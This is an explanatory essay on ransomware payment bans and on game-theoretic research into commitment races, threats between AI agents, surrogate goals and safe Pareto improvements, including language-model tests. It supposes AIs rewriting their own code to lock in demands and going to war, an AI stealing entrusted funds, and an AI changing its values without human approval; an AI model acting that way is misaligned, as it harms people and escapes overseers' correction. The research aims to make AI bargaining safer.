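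On 1 July 2022, Florida followed North Carolina in banning public bodies from paying cyber ransoms. Hunton's *Florida Enacts Law Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Cyber Ransoms* describes the ban as covering state agencies, counties and municipalities, which must also report an attack within 12 hours of discovering it. Unlike North Carolina's law, which includes schools and the state university, Florida's leaves out educational institutions, according to StateScoop.

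The United Kingdom plans to go further by banning ransom payments by the whole public sector and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), published on 3 December, announced the ban, which is not yet law. Ministers intend to put it into the National Security Bill, together with a duty on medium and large organisations to report attacks.

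These bans prohibit or penalize payment, but a hospital with money in the bank can still physically pay. A ransomware gang also differs from Schelling's threatener because it does the damage first and then offers to undo it. If the victim refuses, the gang carries out its threat by doing nothing, at almost no loss to itself. In the earlier receipt-probability example, a threatener with so little to lose went ahead even when success was very unlikely.

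Attackers must also be able to tell whom the ban covers. The British government will inform the infrastructure operators it covers but, for security reasons, will not publish a full list. In *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, Martin (2026) asked how the ban could deter attackers who do not know whether a victim is allowed to pay, and a government spokesperson did not respond. This is less of a problem for schools, councils and hospitals, which are easy to recognise. Even so, experts Martin cites doubt that a partial ban would change whom attackers target, because most ransomware attacks are opportunistic.

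Publishing the list would have its own drawback, because a visible ban protects the firms it covers partly by moving attacks to other firms. Suppose a ban covers a tenth of the firms that a gang might attack, and that these firms used to pay as often as the rest. If the gang cannot tell which firms are covered, its average takings fall by a tenth. It will abandon attacks that were barely worthwhile and continue with the others, hitting the covered firms as often as any others. If it can tell, it has reason to spare them and spend the time on firms that may still pay.

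Total payments can fall even as attacks increase. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) reports that attacks worldwide rose by nearly 50% in 2025, with more than 4,700 confirmed between January and September. Total payouts fell, but the average payout rose as attackers concentrated on high-value targets. The paper suggests that total payouts fell because the security industry responded better. The figures do not isolate the effect of the American bans, which cover only public bodies in two states.

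Those two states offer a better comparison. Florida's schools may still pay ransoms, while North Carolina's may not, so if attackers notice payment bans and respond to them, the ratio of attacks on schools to attacks on counties and cities should be higher in Florida. But attacks are hard to count. The Cabinet Office believes that significant cases go unreported in Britain each year, and Florida began requiring ransomware reports on the same day its ban took effect, so recorded attacks there could rise even if the true number fell.

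## Commitment races and the design of AI agents that resist threats

When two people in Schelling's example bargain by letter, they lose the sale if both sign binding offers before either letter arrives. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems worry about a similar outcome, because software may be able to bind itself in ways that people cannot. Some have proposed agents that would discourage threats or suffer less when a threatener carries one out.

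### Bargaining by letter

Made-up numbers illustrate the payoffs in Schelling's example. A house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller would sell it for anything above $15,000. The buyer can sign a binding offer of $16,000 or wait, and the seller can sign one of $19,000 or wait. If both wait, they agree on $17,500. Each cell gives the buyer's gain and then the seller's, in thousands of dollars.

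| | Seller waits | Seller signs |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer waits | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 4 |
| Buyer signs | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the seller knows that the buyer cannot receive mail, she does best to read his letter before deciding. He expects this, so he signs. She then accepts a gain of 1 rather than lose the sale, and he gains 4.

If neither can receive mail, each has to guess what the other has done. In the only equilibrium where they behave alike, each signs 60% of the time, so 36% of the time both sign and lose the sale. Each gains 1.6 on average, compared with 2.5 if both had waited.

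Schelling also imagined a population in which only some people believe that "cross my heart" binds them. The believers have an advantage because they can make final offers, while everyone else can only bargain. An AI agent that could rewrite its own code, and prove it to others, would have the same advantage over people.

### Binding oneself before looking

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents that choose only by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about, may bind themselves too early. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in and not retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless doing so would invite too many further threats. Each agent therefore gains by committing itself before it learns of the other's commitment, even if it has had little time to think. Kokotajlo called this a commitment race. The outcome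 depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order.

In his example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. But they use different formulas for a fair deal, and each counts any demand for more than its own formula allows as bullying. When they meet years later, neither can back down, and they go to war.

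Two reasonable formulas for dividing a resource can clash. Suppose A and B must divide 100 units, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has bound itself to the second formula and B to the first, their demands total about 117 units.

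One objection is that an advanced AI would foresee this problem and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replied that the pressure to commit early applies before an agent has learned enough to choose well. A second objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answered that an AI could make devastating commitments just by altering its code, that others might find its commitments easier to verify, and that some AIs might be hard to retaliate against. He was not certain that the problem was serious, and his argument depends on agents being able to make commitments that others can check.

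Even then, checking may take time. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, DiGiovanni (2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying each other's commitments is slow, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. The delay has the same effect as the slow post in Schelling's example.

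*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes that agents would have to hurry (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). On this view, an agent can think for as long as it likes if it commits before looking at the other side's commitment. It would in effect refuse incoming messages until it had committed.

If both sides do this, their demands may still clash, so the post proposes penalties that grow with the overlap. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, so an overlap of 2 points destroys 6% of the pie. Worse guesses about the other side's demand lead to larger losses. If both claimed 60%, each would keep only 20%.

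Within days, the post's author acknowledged a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, agreeing to yield to any opponent that had irreversibly committed itself without knowing about the exception. This would avoid some clashes without encouraging anyone to make demands, since those opponents did not know they would be rewarded. But agents that commit blindly would then have an advantage, and the race could start again.

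### Threats that work through prediction

An agent that can run a copy of another agent's program can learn what the other will do without receiving a message. If the other agent has committed to punishing refusal, the target receives the threat just by predicting it accurately. To be unreachable, the target would then have to ignore the threatener's messages and also avoid modelling it.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) showed in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that the ability to predict can hurt the agent that has it. The table below restates one of their games, with the simulator's payoff first.

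| | Simulated agent holds back | Simulated agent presses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator resists | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Simulator yields | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |

If the simulator can't simulate the other agent, the other agent does better by holding back, whatever the simulator does, so the simulator resists and gets 2. If it can simulate the other agent for free, there is a second equilibrium in which the other agent presses, expecting the simulator to find out and yield, and the simulator gets only 1. If simulation were subsidised so that the simulator always used it, only this worse outcome would remain. Like the Copenhagen responders who refused to look, the simulator would gain from being visibly unable to simulate the other agent.

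But refusing to predict others also means losing good bargains. In another of their examples, Alice has $100,000 and is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000, but it could steal everything instead. If she can't check what it will do, she walks away. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is an equilibrium in which the company makes it cooperate 93% of the time. Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without simulating it. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle, cheap enough simulation makes possible an outcome that is better for both sides.

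Prediction can also destroy trust. In a third example, two partners could earn 100 each from a business, and one would then protect her share with a password. If her partner could easily simulate her choice of password, he would steal her share. She would foresee this and refuse to go into business with him. All these results assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate and that only one side can use it.

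An agent might avoid some of these losses by being open only to certain parties. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe two countries disputing territory. One has a strong army and could prove it by admitting the other's inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other country could attack. So it keeps them out, and if the other country thinks a strong army is unlikely, the two go to war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that an efficient settlement is possible if each side can bind itself to reveal its secrets only to a party that has made a matching commitment.

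Their model concerns secrets that a party gives away, whereas an unreachable target avoids receiving information. It also requires more transparency and stronger commitments than they thought any existing institution or AI system could provide. Even sharing the code that contains a commitment could expose the secret the commitment is meant to protect. They suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed system, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out forbidden information.

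### Agents that cannot hear a threat and agents that refuse it

The threat from the earlier numerical example provides a way to compare designs. If the target complies, it loses 4 and the threatener gains 4. If the threatener carries out the punishment, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 3.

A developer could build an agent with no way to receive demands or to model the parties who might make them. Like any unreachable target, it would be safe only from threateners who knew it was unreachable. Others might carry out the punishment, and its owner would lose 10. The agent would also miss deals like Alice's. It would miss fewer if it let offers through and blocked only threats, but then it would need a way to tell a threat from a hard bargain, the distinction over which Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war.

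An agent can instead hear the threat and refuse. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) defend a decision rule that leads to refusal in some cases of blackmail. An agent following this rule chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, given that others may have predicted that output.

"Functional Decision Theory" describes a blackmailer who has written a program that would publish a secret, costing her and the target $1,000,000 each. Once she starts it, only a payment of $1,000 from the target can stop it. She predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees payment. An agent that considers only what to do after the program has started will pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, so the blackmailer starts it. An agent that would refuse even after the program had started never receives the demand, because she foresees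 the refusal and doesn't start it.

This depends on the blackmailer being an extremely good predictor. Suppose she misjudges both payers and refusers with probability e. A refuser loses $1,000,000 × e on average, and a payer loses $1,000 × (1 − e). Refusing is better only if

e < 1/1,001 (about 0.1%).

In the example where the target loses 4 by complying and 10 if punished, refusing is better at any error rate below 2/7, or about 29%. At higher error rates, an agent following Yudkowsky and Soares's rule would comply, so the rule differs from a fixed policy of never giving in.

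The refusing agent can comply but is unwilling to. If the threatener does not know about its policy, or does not believe it, he may punish the agent, just as he would an agent that could not hear him, and its owner would lose 10. But the refusing agent can still hear offers and trade, and it could avoid the punishment if its policy allowed exceptions. A developer could also remove the agent's ability to pay, but the threatener might then turn to the developer, as Schelling's house seller could turn to the third party who held the buyer's bet.

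Refusal also gives no immediate protection against a threatener who committed himself before considering how the target would respond. A reader commenting on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that refusing still punishes the earlier decision to lock in a demand, so fewer people will make such demands if they usually fail. The post's author thought this might work even against simpler minds, but only if they could anticipate some part of how the target decides. The deterrent would come too late for a target facing a single threatener who anticipated nothing.

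### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent to draw threats away from what its owner cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the next year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could have made his agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself.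 If the agent refused and she burned the money, Bob would lose nothing.

In the numerical example, suppose the agent gives in 60% of the time. With an ordinary threat, its owner loses 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 on average. With a threat against the surrogate goal, the owner loses only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The threatener gains 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average either way. A surrogate goal therefore protects the owner from harm when the agent refuses and the threat is carried out, but it does not prevent extortion, and the owner still loses 4 whenever the agent gives in.

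Alice must believe that the agent really cares about the burned money. If she has never heard of the surrogate goal, she makes her usual threat and the agent responds as it would have without the goal, so Bob is no worse off than before. This is an advantage over deafness and refusal, where the owner can lose 10 if the threatener doesn't know about them. But if the agent cares equally about both outcomes, Alice has no reason to choose the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, although this would change how it treats someone who ignores the surrogate goal.

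Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed the idea into a broader theory of safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. DiGiovanni gives another example, in which agents agree that if bargaining fails, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Neither arrangement requires the parties to agree on what is fair, so both avoid the problem Kokotajlo's AIs faced.

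Agents may still disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni also warns that an agent might demand more once failed bargaining does it less harm, and the other side might then refuse to take part. One answer is for each agent to make the demands it would have made if the other had not taken part, but the other side has to be able to verify this. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that can be verified afterwards and found that even determining whether one exists can be computationally hard.

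DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. An agent that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to avoid excessive demands that would provoke threats against that goal, but an agent that sets its demands first does not. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. If they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni proposes a narrow exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans.

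### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help to test whether language models could follow a surrogate goal. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the surrogate goal should be as likely to give in to the second threat as it was to the first. Each scenario also had a pointless version, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

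Some models tended never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore adjusted the instructions until the models gave in to some real threats and generally ignored pointless ones. They then sampled 20 responses to each threat.

The simplest method was a prompt explaining the surrogate goal. Another was fine-tuning (further training on examples), which the researchers tried only on GPT-3.5. The remaining methods used three separate requests. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. In one variant, they also fine-tuned the model to do the rewriting.

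The test for side effects used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, because a surrogate goal should not make an agent waste effort preventing fires that have nothing to do with extortion.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Approximate change when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
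| Fine-tuning | Best | 9 points |
| Three separate steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects, and Oesterheld and colleagues favoured it overall, but it did not work well with every model. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many of the threats that they had usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. They fine-tuned the models in April 2024, and the models they used are several generations behind those of late 2026.

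The tests also covered only the target's side. No other agent had to decide whether to make a threat or whether to aim it at the surrogate goal, so the results do not show that threateners would believe the goal was real or switch to the harmless threat. Models could only give in or refuse, whereas in practice Bob might respond to hostile advertisements with a campaign of his own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

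DiGiovanni plans to test models for a different weakness, which is recommending irreversible commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to others. He also wants to test whether models reason correctly about safe Pareto improvements after an explanation of the concept. In his informal experience, the models available in April 2026 mostly reasoned poorly about the concept, even with substantial background material.
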